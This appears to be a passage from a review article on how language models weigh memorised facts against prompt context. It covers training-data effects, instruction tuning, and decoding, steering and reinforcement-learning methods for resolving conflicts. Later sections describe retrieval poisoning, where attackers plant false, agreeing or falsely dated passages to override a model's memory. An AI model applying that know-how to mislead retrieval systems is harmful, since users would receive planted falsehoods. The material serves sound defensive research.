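There is little evidence on how well detectors transfer between datasets, and much of it is indirect. Sun and colleagues report results for three older detectors based on internal states. With Llama-3-8B, these had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.71 on RAGTruth but only 0.50 to 0.52 on Dolly, which is close to chance. The two datasets contain different tasks and errors, so the drop may reflect harder cases as well as poor transfer.

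Error probes and confidence training tend to carry over better when the prompt or questions change less. In *HACK*, probes trained to find errors when questions had one introduction also worked when they had another. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 2,000 examples from one set of questions to state better-calibrated confidence. Calibration error fell by 10.9% on similar questions and 8.0% on other datasets. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports mixed results from earlier work. GPT-3 learned to express uncertainty about mathematics and stayed reasonably calibrated when the problems changed, but models trained to predict whether their own free-form answers were right had difficulty with new kinds of question.

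Probes are harder to transfer between models, because a probe learns directions in one model's internal vectors and another model may represent the same information differently. *HACK* also found that models made different errors even on questions they could all answer, so one model's errors are poor training data for a detector meant for another.

Methods that use only token probabilities or sampled answers don't need new probes, but their cutoffs may still need to change. For example, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral would need different cutoffs.

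## How does training set the balance between memory and prompt?

The base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral have the same architecture, so any difference in their confidence comes from training. Training also determines how much a model relies on its weights and how much on its prompt, although the usual objective mentions neither. During pretraining, the model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, and its loss on that token is

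−ln p(correct token | all earlier text).

Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. Storing a fact can do this, and so can learning to read earlier text.

### A corpus with one fixed fact and one that changes

Suppose a corpus consists of thousands of short documents like these.

| Document | Text |
|---|---|
| 1 | The capital of Poland is Warsaw. Tonight's speaker is Ada. Please welcome Ada. |
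| 2 | The capital of Poland is Warsaw. Tonight's speaker is Tomas. Please welcome Tomas. |
| 3 | The capital of Poland is Warsaw. Tonight's speaker is Noor. Please welcome Noor. |

Nothing earlier in a document reveals "Warsaw", so the model can predict it only by storing the fact. If there are 100 equally common speakers, the model can only guess the first mention of the name, and its average loss there is at least ln 100, or about 4.6. Memory alone does no better on the second mention, but copying the name from the previous sentence brings the loss close to zero. Training on this corpus therefore teaches the model both to store facts and to use what it reads in the context.

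If a document named Warsaw twice, a model could predict the second mention either from memory or by copying the first. The loss alone wouldn't favour either strategy, so the balance would depend on which one the model learned first and which made fewer errors.

A model usually needs to encounter a fact several times to store it. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an earlier experiment that inserted invented facts into training text. Each encounter slightly strengthened the model's memory of a fact, but the gain faded unless the fact came up again. Varied wording also helps. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared training on one repeated statement with training on restatements, questions and implications of the same fact. Qwen3 models trained on the repeated statement scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking,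 but the gap was only 3 to 4 points for models trained on varied examples. The paper describes the smaller gap as a sign of more flexible use of the stored fact.

### Early experiments with handwritten characters

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) investigated which properties of training data lead a network to use its context. They used images of handwritten characters, which let them vary one property at a time. Each sequence showed eight characters with their labels, then a ninth character whose label the network had to predict. Each character usually kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise it. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could instead find its label in the context.

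After training, one test used new characters with arbitrary labels, which the network could learn only from the context. Another used familiar characters that were absent from the context, so the network had to rely on its weights.

Training on more bursty sequences improved the network's use of the context and weakened its memory. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect, but the network needed both burstiness and many characters. Use of the context also improved when a character's label changed between sequences or when its drawings varied more. The speaker's name in the small corpus has most of these properties, since it appears twice in quick succession, is one of many names, and changes between documents.

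In these experiments, whatever strengthened one strategy weakened the other. The two coexisted only when some characters were much more common than others. Chan and colleagues made the frequency of the character at rank r proportional to

1 / r^α.

When all characters were equally common (α = 0), the network used only the context. At α = 1, the tenth most common character appears a tenth as often as the most common one. With this distribution, the network memorised the ten most common characters but never the rare ones, and it could still learn new characters from the context. Word frequencies in many languages also have an α of about 1, but Chan and colleagues call the match coincidental.

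### Strategies that compete and share parts

Chan and colleagues also noticed that some networks relied on the context early in training and later moved towards memory. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, traced this change in a network with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. They tested the network by swapping labels in the context, so that if training had paired character X with 24 and Y with 25, the test paired X with 25 and Y with 24. When asked about X, the network answered 25 early in training, matching the context, and 24 later, matching what it had learned in training.

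In the later strategy, the network used what it had memorised to choose among the labels in the context, regardless of which characters they accompanied. This was not pure memory, because the network did little better than chance when the right label was missing from the context. GPT-2 XL may have done something similar when it chose a true sentence about a capital over a false one.

Both strategies used the same second-layer heads, which copied a label to the output, but the first-layer heads changed. At first they attended to the previous token, which linked each label to the character beside it, and later they attended to the current token.

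The slower, memory-based strategy helped the context strategy develop by building this shared part. When Singh and colleagues trained a network on sequences that it could solve only from the context, it learned very slowly. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer from a network that had finished training on the ordinary sequences. But when a network had fully developed the memory-based strategy first, the context strategy never appeared.

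They summarise the race in a small mathematical model:

loss = (E_c + μ) · E_m + α‖a‖²‖d‖².

E_c and E_m are the errors of the context strategy and the memory-based strategy. The vectors a and d represent the parts unique to each strategy, and the last term penalises having both. Here α sets the strength of that penalty and is unrelated to character frequency. The context strategy develops first because a is shorter than d and so quicker to learn. But if μ is above zero, the loss can reach zero only when E_m does, so the memory-based strategy eventually takes over.

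The model implies that the context strategy should last if it is no worse in the long run (μ = 0). Singh and colleagues tested this by making the matching character in the context identical to the one in the question, instead of a different drawing of it. Both the small network and one with 12 layers then kept using the context.

### Repetition, errors and rare facts

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, used sentences instead of images. They trained an 8-layer transformer on biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and major. They held out another 50,000 people to test whether the model could use facts about them that appeared only in the prompt. The training text, test passages and questions were all worded differently, so the model could not answer by matching whole sentences.

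When each training document described a person only once, the model learned to recall the facts but not to read them from a prompt. With two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people in every document, in random order, the model learned to read facts from a prompt first and to recall trained facts later. It consistently followed a passage that contradicted a fact it had learned, even though it gave trained facts an average probability of 0.998 when no passage was present.

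Kim and colleagues then replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of the values in the first paragraph about a person with wrong ones and left the second paragraph correct. With 1% of the values wrong, copying from the first paragraph can be right at most about 99% of the time, whereas recalling a well-learned fact can be right every time. Early in training, the model still followed a passage that contradicted its memory, but as its recall improved, it relied more on memory. It then became worse at reading facts from a passage about people it had not learned about.

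Unequal frequencies prevented much of this loss. The table shows how often the model read a stranger's details correctly at the end of training.

| Values replaced in the first paragraph | All people equally common | Frequency proportional to 1/rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

Reading the passage probably remained useful for rare people, because the model had not learned enough about them to rely on memory. When memory and the passage conflicted, the model came to favour memory for the most common 5% of people but continued to favour the passage for the rarest 5%, even for some whose details it could recall. Without the errors, unequal frequencies were not enough to produce this preference for memory, and the model mostly followed the passage however confident its recall was.

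Kim and colleagues conclude that repetition, some inconsistency and unequal frequencies must occur together for a model to use both memory and the prompt well. Their experiments support this for the setup they tested, but recall failed to develop when they doubled the number of people to 100,000 or raised the frequency exponent from 1 to 2. The right amount of each probably depends on the size of the model and the length of training.

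### Reused paths and shortcuts

In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) also trained small transformers from scratch, but they represented knowledge as a graph. Each node is a person or thing, each link is a relation, and an answer is a path from one node to another. In one task, the prompt lists the links the model may use. In the other, the prompt gives only the start and end nodes, so the path has to come from the weights.

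Suppose the full graph contains a direct link from John to Scott, but the prompt lists only John → Kim and Kim → Scott. A model that answers "John → Scott" has used a link from memory that the prompt does not allow, which Dai and colleagues call path reuse.

They studied it with a ten-node graph that had almost 4 million possible training examples. When the network trained on 20% of them, it first learned to produce links that existed in the full graph and only later learned to keep to those in the prompt. When it trained on 0.1%, it kept producing links that weren't in the prompt, even as its loss continued to fall. They therefore attribute path reuse to early training or too few training examples.

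In the biographies, by contrast, reading developed before recall, so early training doesn't always favour memory. Which ability appears first seems to depend on which is easier to learn. A ten-node graph has at most 90 links to memorise, while finding a permitted path through a list requires a search. The biographies contained 200,000 details to memorise, but reading one required little more than finding and copying it.

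Path reuse resembles the errors models make on the altered puzzles, where they apply a famous solution that the prompt has ruled out. The large models in those tests had finished training, so an explanation based on early training doesn't account for their errors well. A shortage of examples might explain them, if altered versions of famous puzzles are rare in training text.

#### How a path becomes too short

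The second error, path compression, occurs when the model answers from memory. If the true path is David → John → Kim → Scott, the model might skip John and write "David → Kim → Scott", although no link joins David to Kim. Dai and colleagues studied this with graphs of 1,000 nodes divided into communities, with links more common within communities than between them. The table shows the percentage of paths in which every link was real after 1, 7 and 49 epochs (passes through the training data).

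| Communities | Chance of a link within / between communities | Epoch 1 | Epoch 7 | Epoch 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 / 0.01 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| 50 | 0.6 / 0.01 | 96.7 | 97.8 | 89.8 |
| 100 | 0.1 / 0.02 | 96.2 | 97.0 | 83.1 |

In one closely examined graph, the most common error was a jump to a node three links away. Over time, the errors shifted towards nodes with many outgoing links and often skipped the nodes that connect communities.

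Dai and colleagues suggest that the network confuses nodes that often appear near each other in a path with nodes that are directly linked. In a simplified version with jumps of at most two links, the probability of writing y after x is

p(y | x) = λ₁T(x, y) + λ₂T²(x, y),

where T is the chance of reaching y in one random step, T² is the chance of reaching it in two, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ sum to one. Suppose David links to five people, each of whom links to Kim and to one other person. With λ₁ = 0.7 and λ₂ = 0.3, each of the five gets a probability of 0.7 × 1/5 = 0.14. Kim gets 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.15, so the network skips the person in between.

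This shows how a shortcut could arise, but Dai and colleagues assumed the mixture of one-step and two-step jumps and did not measure it in the trained networks. The formula also leaves out the destination, which is in the prompt and should help determine the next step.

They found a similar pattern in ordinary language. They trained Qwen3-style models with 6 to 24 layers on 80-word stories that Gemini wrote from paths through a graph of 500 people. The ratio of generated path length to true path length peaked early in training, then settled at a lower level even though the loss was already low. This ratio is weaker evidence than a count of false links, since a story can leave someone out without including a false link.

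Dai and colleagues say that path compression happens late in training, when the network overfits. The clearest decline came after dozens of passes through the same data, but large models are usually trained on most of their text only a few times. The result may therefore apply better to facts repeated very often in the training text than to a large corpus as a whole.

### Do larger models develop in the same way?

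The best evidence comes from the Pythia models, whose developers published copies of each model from many points in training. Kim and colleagues tested these copies on the capitals of real countries, the capitals of invented countries, and false statements about real capitals. As in the small model, the ability to read an answer from the prompt developed before the ability to recall one from memory. The models first followed the false statements, then increasingly answered from memory. At the end of training, they could still read the capitals of invented countries from the prompt. The shift towards memory appeared in models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and was strongest in the largest.

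This agreement makes the small experiments more credible, but it does not show that the same properties of the data caused the pattern in Pythia. Pythia's training text combines repetition, errors and unequal frequencies, and Kim and colleagues did not retrain the model with any one of these removed. They warn that removing duplicates from training data might harm a model's use of context, but this is also untested at this scale. Developers mostly remove text that recurs across documents, whereas the experiment varied repetition within a document.

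The final balance in Pythia also depends on how the model is tested. In Kim and colleagues' question format, Pythia-6.9B gave the memorised capital in 86.8% of conflicts and the prompt's capital in 5.3%. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the same model preferred the prompt's capital 54% of the time after a single false sentence. The direction in which a model moves during training is therefore better supported than any particular final rate.

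The work of Chan and colleagues suggests that a model should hold more firmly to rules it has met often in training. But *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports the opposite for models that made decisions over time from noisy evidence. More exposure may strengthen a stored fact without making every kind of learned rule harder to overturn.

### The rise and fall of context use in instruction tuning

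After pretraining, developers usually train a model further on instructions paired with good responses, and many of these instructions come with a text to use. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that this instruction tuning makes a model follow its context more at first, but that the effect then reverses. In Llama-2-7B, the share of conflicts between context and memory in which the model followed the context rose from 30% to 60% early in tuning, then fell to about 35%. Scores on standard benchmarks kept improving as this share fell. The same rise and fall appeared in Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and with three different sets of instructions.

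Goyal and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for why tuning Llama-2-7B on the Alpaca instruction dataset reduced its use of context. Use of context still fell when they removed examples that mentioned countries or capitals, which ruled out the possibility that tuning had taught the model the facts that the test contradicted. It also fell when they kept only the roughly 30% of examples that came with a context, so a shortage of such examples did not explain the drop.

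They attribute the fall to examples whose context merely repeats what the model has already learned. For example, a model needs the context to answer which instrument Emmy loved playing, but it may be able to answer from memory that Einstein loved playing the violin.

The effect of each kind of example changes during training. In standard training, an example pushes up the logit of the right answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already assigns to that answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p starts at 0.05 for Emmy and 0.80 for Einstein. The pushes are proportional to 0.95 and 0.20, so the Emmy example has the larger effect and the model learns to use the text. If p later reaches 0.98 for Emmy and 0.90 for Einstein, the pushes are proportional to 0.02 and 0.10. The Einstein example now has the larger effect, and the model can improve on it by using what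 it has memorized about Einstein. Goyal and colleagues prove that attention shifts in this way in a one-layer transformer under simplifying assumptions.

To test the explanation in Llama-2-7B, they measured how well the model could predict each Alpaca response without its context, removed the 25% of examples with the most predictable responses, and tuned the model on the rest. The model's use of context then barely fell, and it did not fall at all after the same filtering of SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The smaller training set is unlikely to be the reason, because the fall had persisted when they discarded about 70% of Alpaca. The filter may also have removed examples that were easy in other ways, so the test supports the explanation but does not fully isolate it.

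Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, offer a different explanation. They found that tuned models became worse at using a supplied text when the prompt had the chat format. In the 2024 version of the paper, they report that few instructions in three common datasets depend on a supplied text, and suggest that models therefore learn to give less weight to what the user writes. A shortage of such instructions can't be the whole explanation, since Goyal's group saw the decline even when every example had a context. But on both accounts, tuning data contain too few examples in which the model needs the text.

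#### Higher or lower than before tuning?

If a model's reliance on context rises and then falls during instruction tuning, it can still end up either higher or lower than in the base model. Kim and colleagues tested two models before and after instruction tuning. When the prompt conflicted with the model's memory, Pythia-6.9B gave the prompt's answer 5.3% of the time before tuning and 77.7% after. For OLMo-7B, the share rose from 38.9% to 71.6%. They didn't test the models partway through tuning, so they could have missed a higher peak.

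*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found the opposite in three model families. After a brief false statement, the instruction-tuned models followed the prompt much less often than the base models, partly because they more often gave neither answer. After a coherent false passage, the difference almost disappeared, and both versions followed it in 88 to 100% of cases. These opposite results fit the mixed effects of post-training that Fouilhé and colleagues found.

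Some of these differences may come from what the context adds during tuning. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) tuned Qwen3 models on knowledge-heavy questions with up to eight relevant documents. More documents made the models better at using supporting text, but less accurate without any text and easier to mislead with false text. Here, training with context made the models rely on it more. This may be because the documents supplied facts the models had not yet learned, whereas the examples that Goyal and colleagues blame for the fall in reliance repeated facts the model already knew.

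## How can reliance on the prompt be changed, and at what cost?

A model's memory and its prompt can each be right or wrong. Any method that makes the model rely more on its prompt can therefore make it easier to mislead, as happened with the tuned Qwen3 models, and any method that makes it rely less can make it miss corrections in the prompt.

| | Context right | Context wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory right** | The passage and the weights both support Warsaw | The passage names London as Poland's capital, and only memory gives the right answer |
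| **Memory wrong** | The passage reports Spain's win in the 2026 final, and only the passage gives the right answer | The passage names Portugal as the 2026 champion, the weights favour Argentina, and the model should abstain |

A model that always follows the prompt gets the capital of Poland wrong, and one that always relies on memory gets the World Cup wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both sources are right for 50 of 100 questions, only the context for 30, only memory for 10 and neither for 10. Always following the context gives 80 right answers, and always following memory gives 60. If attackers then add false documents until only memory is right for 30 questions and only the context for 10, following the context gives 60 and following memory gives 80. A model that chose the better source for each question would score 90 in both settings, but it would need evidence about the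 sources to do so.

### Changing the output probabilities

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding for models that pay too little attention to a passage. For each new token, the model runs once with the passage and once without it, and the method combines the two sets of logits:

z_new = (1 + α) · z_with − α · z_without.

At α = 0 this is ordinary decoding. A larger α favours tokens that the passage makes more likely. The method needs no training, so it can be applied to any model whose logits are available.

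In one example, LLaMA received a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answered that Argentina had won two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Two" leads "Three" by 5 logits without the document and by 1 with it. At α = 1, "Three" then leads by 2 × (−1) − (−5) = 3 logits, which raises its share of the two answers' combined probability from 27% to 95%.

Suppose the same numbers apply to Warsaw and London, with Warsaw leading by 5 without the false passage and by 1 with it. The model would normally still answer Warsaw. Context-aware decoding uses the same formula whether or not the passage is true, so it would make the model answer London, also with 95% probability.

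The published tests used questions with their original passages and with passages in which another name replaced the answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the passage under ordinary decoding (before the arrow) and context-aware decoding (after it).

| Model | Original passages | Passages with a replaced answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 23.8 → 34.0 | 9.6 → 37.7 |
| GPT-Neo-20B | 22.8 → 32.1 | 16.1 → 36.8 |
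| FLAN-T5-11B | 85.5 → 82.5 | 73.0 → 77.1 |

The tests therefore covered both true and false context, but they counted the replacement name as correct. If the replacement is a planted falsehood, LLaMA-30B's result in the last column means that it repeated the falsehood almost four times as often after the change. Shi and colleagues attribute FLAN-T5's small loss to its earlier training on the original questions. FLAN-T5 also had less to gain because it already followed passages well.

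The method suits tasks where the answer is judged only against the supplied text. On news summaries, with α = 0.5, a score for factual consistency with the article rose from 76.8 to 87.8 for LLaMA-30B. Closed-book answers stay the same, because without a passage the two sets of logits are equal and the formula returns them unchanged. Most of the extra computation comes from running the model a second time for every token.

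Context-aware decoding can also amplify the effect of irrelevant text. Such text often changes the logits, although Shi and colleagues say that a passage unrelated to the next token leaves them unchanged and so has no effect. For example, a sentence about the Honda Civic led Llama-3 to give Japanese as the original language of a French film. Suppose French leads Japanese by 2 logits without such a sentence and by 0.5 with it. Ordinary decoding still gives French, but context-aware decoding at α = 1 puts Japanese ahead by 1.

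CK-PLUG, a decoding method from 2025, intervenes only where the passage conflicts with the model's memory. It detects conflicts from how the passage changes the model's confidence, then adjusts the token probabilities at those points. A setting controls which source it favours. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) tested it on three sets of questions, with both true and false passages. CK-PLUG raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 68.8% to 70.0% with true passages but lowered it from 10.9% to 9.2% with false ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 61.0% with true passages and from 21.4% to 12.8% with false ones.

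These results may understate what CK-PLUG can do. The researchers were presenting a rival method, and their prompt made CK-PLUG answer immediately, while the unmodified model could reason first. The comparison also didn't include a closed-book test of CK-PLUG. But even perfect detection of conflict would not distinguish corrections from falsehoods. In the invented example, the correction about Argentina and the falsehood about Poland produced the same logits, so a method that measures only the size of the conflict would treat them alike.

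### Changing the internal state

Li and colleagues found that attention heads can change roles between conflicts, and designed a method, Just Run Twice (JuICE), that allows for this. It can push a model towards either its prior belief or the supplied context without retraining.

The method first scales each attention head's output up or down and measures how this changes the probability of the wanted answer. The researchers used only four examples for this step, each in three versions: with no false statement, with one false sentence, and with a coherent false paragraph. They kept the heads for which scaling did not lower the probability in any version, then selected the best five or ten for each direction of scaling.

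The model then answers each prompt in two runs. The first run is unmodified and saves the outputs of the selected heads. In the second run, the method adds a scaled copy of each saved output s to the head's current output o:

o_new = o + β·s.

The saved copies protect against heads changing roles during the intervention, because each copy keeps the direction that the head's output had in the original run. In Li and colleagues' small theoretical model, two heads together copy from the prompt. Once the first is removed, the second starts to recall the fact instead, so removing both also removes the recall that the experimenter wanted.

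The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six kinds of fact when the aim was to strengthen memory. "Pruned" is the method from *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, which removes heads.

| Model | No passage | One false sentence | Coherent false paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unmodified | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma, pruned | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Gemma, JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
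| Llama 2, unmodified | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2, pruned | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2, JuICE | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

JuICE restored most of the lost answers with little change in average closed-book accuracy, while pruning lowered Gemma's accuracy by 17 points. A version of JuICE that scaled the same heads in a single run reached only 59.4% and 52.7% in Gemma's two conflict conditions. The heads were selected using only questions about capitals, but they also worked for questions about athletes, authors and companies.

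Some losses are not visible in the averages. Llama 2's closed-book accuracy on company founders fell from 57.5% to 53.0%. When the researchers varied the wording of the prompts, Gemma's closed-book accuracy on capitals fell from 94.6% to 85.9%, although its average over all six kinds of fact fell by less than one point.

Li and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, counting the prompt's answer as correct. JuICE had the highest average over five datasets in all six models. But four of the datasets test whether a model follows an instruction, such as ending a proverb with an unusual word. On the fifth, which has questions about passages with a replaced answer, context-aware decoding beat JuICE in three models, including OLMo (41.0% against 27.4%).

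These experiments fix in advance whether the model should trust its memory or the prompt, then score only the answer from that source. They don't test whether a model set to trust its memory still accepts a true correction, or how setting it to trust the prompt affects closed-book accuracy. Li and colleagues leave the choice of source to the user, and acknowledge that saving outputs from the first run uses extra memory and may slow the model.

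#### Steering with features

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, used sparse autoencoder features instead of attention heads. They collected cases where the passage conflicted with the model's memory and grouped them by which of the two the model's answer matched. They then selected the features whose activity was most informative about which answer the model gave, and averaged each one's activity over the relevant group.

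To steer towards memory, their method, SpARE, removes features associated with following the passage and adds features associated with memory. If z_i is a feature's current activity, and c_i and m_i are its typical activities when the model follows the passage or memory, the amounts are

removed_i = min(z_i, c_i), added_i = max(m_i − z_i, 0).

Here c_i is zero for features associated with memory, and m_i is zero for features associated with the passage. If a passage feature has an activity of 2 and a typical value of 3, the method removes 2, since it can't remove more activity than the feature has. If a memory feature has an activity of 1 and a typical value of 4, the method adds 3. The method then converts both sets of changes back into directions in the residual stream, multiplies them by a chosen strength and applies them at the last position of the prompt, in a few middle or later layers.

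When the answer in a passage had been replaced, steering towards the passage raised the share of answers that followed it from 42.7% to 77.7% in Llama-3-8B and from 46.0% to 73.8% in Gemma-2-9B. Steering towards memory raised the share of memorised answers from 26.6% to 47.5% in Llama-3-8B and from 26.3% to 44.1% in Gemma-2-9B, still less than half in both models.

SpARE depends on both removing and adding features. When the researchers only removed features, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds of answer, and when they only added features, the models did worse than without steering. SpARE disrupted answers that already came from the wanted source about as little as worked examples in the prompt did, and less than other steering methods did.

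That is a narrow test of side effects, because every question came with a conflicting passage. It doesn't show how steering affects answers to closed-book questions or to questions where a true passage corrects an error. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the method may not carry over to long answers or questions that need several steps.

They did find that a probe on the middle layers could detect whether a passage agreed with the model's memory. A system could therefore intervene only when the probe detected a conflict, but, as with CK-PLUG, it would still need a way to choose between the two sources. The single direction that Minder and colleagues found has the same limit, since someone has to choose its value.

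### Changing the weights

Researchers can also train a model on counterfactual passages, which contradict what it has already learned. The effect depends on the target answer. If a passage names London as the capital of Poland, training the model to answer "London" teaches it to follow the prompt, while training it to answer "Warsaw" teaches it to rely on what it learned earlier.

Minder and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer from either the prompt or prior knowledge, depending on an instruction. Pair accuracy, which requires the right answer under both instructions, reached 85 to 95% in Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2. On kinds of question absent from training, the tuned Llama models did better than the untuned ones, but worse than on the kinds they were trained on.

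This training makes the model easier to control, but the instruction always reveals the right choice. Pair accuracy therefore measures whether the model follows the instruction in conflicts, not whether it can recognise a false passage. It also excludes closed-book questions.

#### Rewarding an answer the passage would suppress

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* introduces Knowledgeable-R1, a method that tries to teach the choice without such an instruction. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers and training makes the better ones more likely. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct, wherever it came from.

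Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly when a false passage is persuasive. Suppose a model sees the London passage and answers "London" four times. All four answers get a reward of zero, so none scores higher than the others and the model learns nothing from them.

Knowledgeable-R1 therefore also generates answers without the passage. It then compares both groups as possible answers to the prompt that contains the passage. Each answer gets an advantage,

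A = (R − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards.

If three of the four closed-book answers are "Warsaw", the mean reward over all eight answers is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. "Warsaw" gets an advantage of +1.29, and every wrong answer gets −0.77. Training makes "Warsaw" more likely even when the false passage is present. When the passage is right and memory is wrong, the same comparison trains the model to follow the passage.

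The full objective also rewards correct answers both with and without the passage. Because most passages are useful, the model could learn to stop using its memory altogether. To prevent this, a further weight reduces the penalty when a memorised answer does worse than average.

The training data for the main conflict tests contained equal numbers of true and false passages. The fine-tuned models learned from this same mixture, with an instruction to favour memory when it conflicts with the passage. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over three sets of questions.

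| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: true | Qwen2.5-7B: false | Llama-3.1-8B: true | Llama-3.1-8B: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage, no training | 68.8 | 10.9 | 67.8 | 21.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 74.8 | 22.6 | 75.3 | 38.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78.3 | 24.2 | 80.1 | 38.8 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2 | 36.9 | 78.0 | 47.0 |

The test of Knowledgeable-R1 is the most complete of those described here, because it gives the same trained model both true and false passages and always counts the true answer as correct. Knowledgeable-R1 resisted false passages best in both models. With true passages, it scored 1 to 2 points below ordinary reinforcement learning, the closest alternative, so the abstract's claim of no degradation is correct relative to the untrained model but not relative to that alternative.

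The balance between a model's prior belief and the supplied context is adjustable. On one set of questions, doubling the weight on answers that use the passage raised Qwen's accuracy from 75.5% to 78.0% when the passage was true and lowered it from 37.3% to 32.7% when it was false.

The abstract also reports a gain of 22.89% in counterfactual cases. This is Qwen's average gain over ordinary reinforcement learning, in percentage points, on questions it could answer without a passage. Llama's corresponding gain was about 10 points.

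#### Better judgement or better memory?

The paper groups some of Qwen's results by which source was right before training. On questions with several planted conflicts, Knowledgeable-R1 reached 79.6% accuracy when only memory was right, compared with 46.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. When only the passage was right, it reached 69.1%, compared with 72.2%. A simple shift towards memory should have reduced accuracy much more when only the passage was right, so the model had learned something about when to use each source.

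Part of the gain came from improved recall. On multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine several facts, Qwen's closed-book accuracy rose from 26.8% to 36.2%, compared with 32.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Training on questions from the same collection may have taught the model facts or helped it recall them. This would also explain why it answered some questions correctly when neither its original memory nor the passage supported the right answer.

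Another result suggests that the false passages contained useful clues. On the multi-hop questions used for that test, the trained model scored 36.7% with no passage and 43.9% with a false one. A passage with one altered fact may still supply the other facts needed, or its style may reveal the alteration. An attacker who writes a falsehood carefully could leave out either clue.

The model's resistance also depended on how often it met false passages in training.

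| Share of false passages in training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.3 | 17.3 |
| 25% | 20.0 | 29.3 |
| 50% | 26.9 | 43.9 |

The figures are Qwen's accuracy with false passages. The researchers take the small gain at 1% as proof that the method teaches the model to distinguish reliable from unreliable context. But most of the resistance to false passages appeared only when they were common in training. A model trained on an even mixture may therefore rely too little on a well-kept archive or too much on a collection under attack.

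There is some evidence that the benefits of this training transfer. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a question set not used in training, Knowledgeable-R1 beat ordinary reinforcement learning by about 4 points in both models. But the passages supplied with those questions mixed useful text with distractions, so the result is better evidence of ignoring irrelevant text than of resisting planted falsehoods.

### Updating stale facts and resisting planted ones

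These methods can favour a source, and evidence about the source could determine how strongly to apply them. In context-aware decoding, for example, a positive α favours the passage, α = 0 leaves the model unchanged, and α = −1 removes the term that includes the passage, leaving the closed-book distribution.

A recent report from a well-kept archive might justify a positive α, while a page that anyone can edit might call for α = −1. If the page is unreliable and the model's closed-book answer is also likely to be out of date, neither value helps and the system should abstain. This policy is only an illustration, since the published tests of context-aware decoding set α by task instead of by source.

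Some evidence that helps a model correct stale facts gives little protection against an attacker. A recent date is a good reason to prefer an honest report, but an attacker can put any date on a false one. An attacker who can write several passages can also make them agree. Jeripity Venkata cites an earlier study in which models gave the memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time when they received 50 to 100 passages, so a large number of planted copies could override what a model has memorised. Knowledgeable-R1 held up better in a smaller test, where its accuracy fell from 43.9% with one misleading passage to 40.1% with eight.

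Evidence from outside the text is harder to forge. For example, a system may know who can add documents to a collection, or whether a separately maintained record confirms a claim. It can then leave out suspect documents before the model reads anything. But a strict filter can also exclude the first source to report a real change.

Since context-aware decoding appeared, the more common error has probably changed from ignoring the prompt to following it when it is false. LLaMA-30B rarely gave the answer substituted into the prompt, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always followed a single false sentence in Jeripity Venkata's tests. The two tests are not directly comparable, but making these newer models rely more on the prompt would correct few errors and may make them even less likely to reject false statements.

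Users of these closed models also can't edit their attention heads or features, but they can ask a question once with the passage and once without it. If the answers agree, there is no conflict to resolve, although both could be wrong. If the answers differ, their system can check the source, then either state in the prompt which answer to trust or decline to answer.
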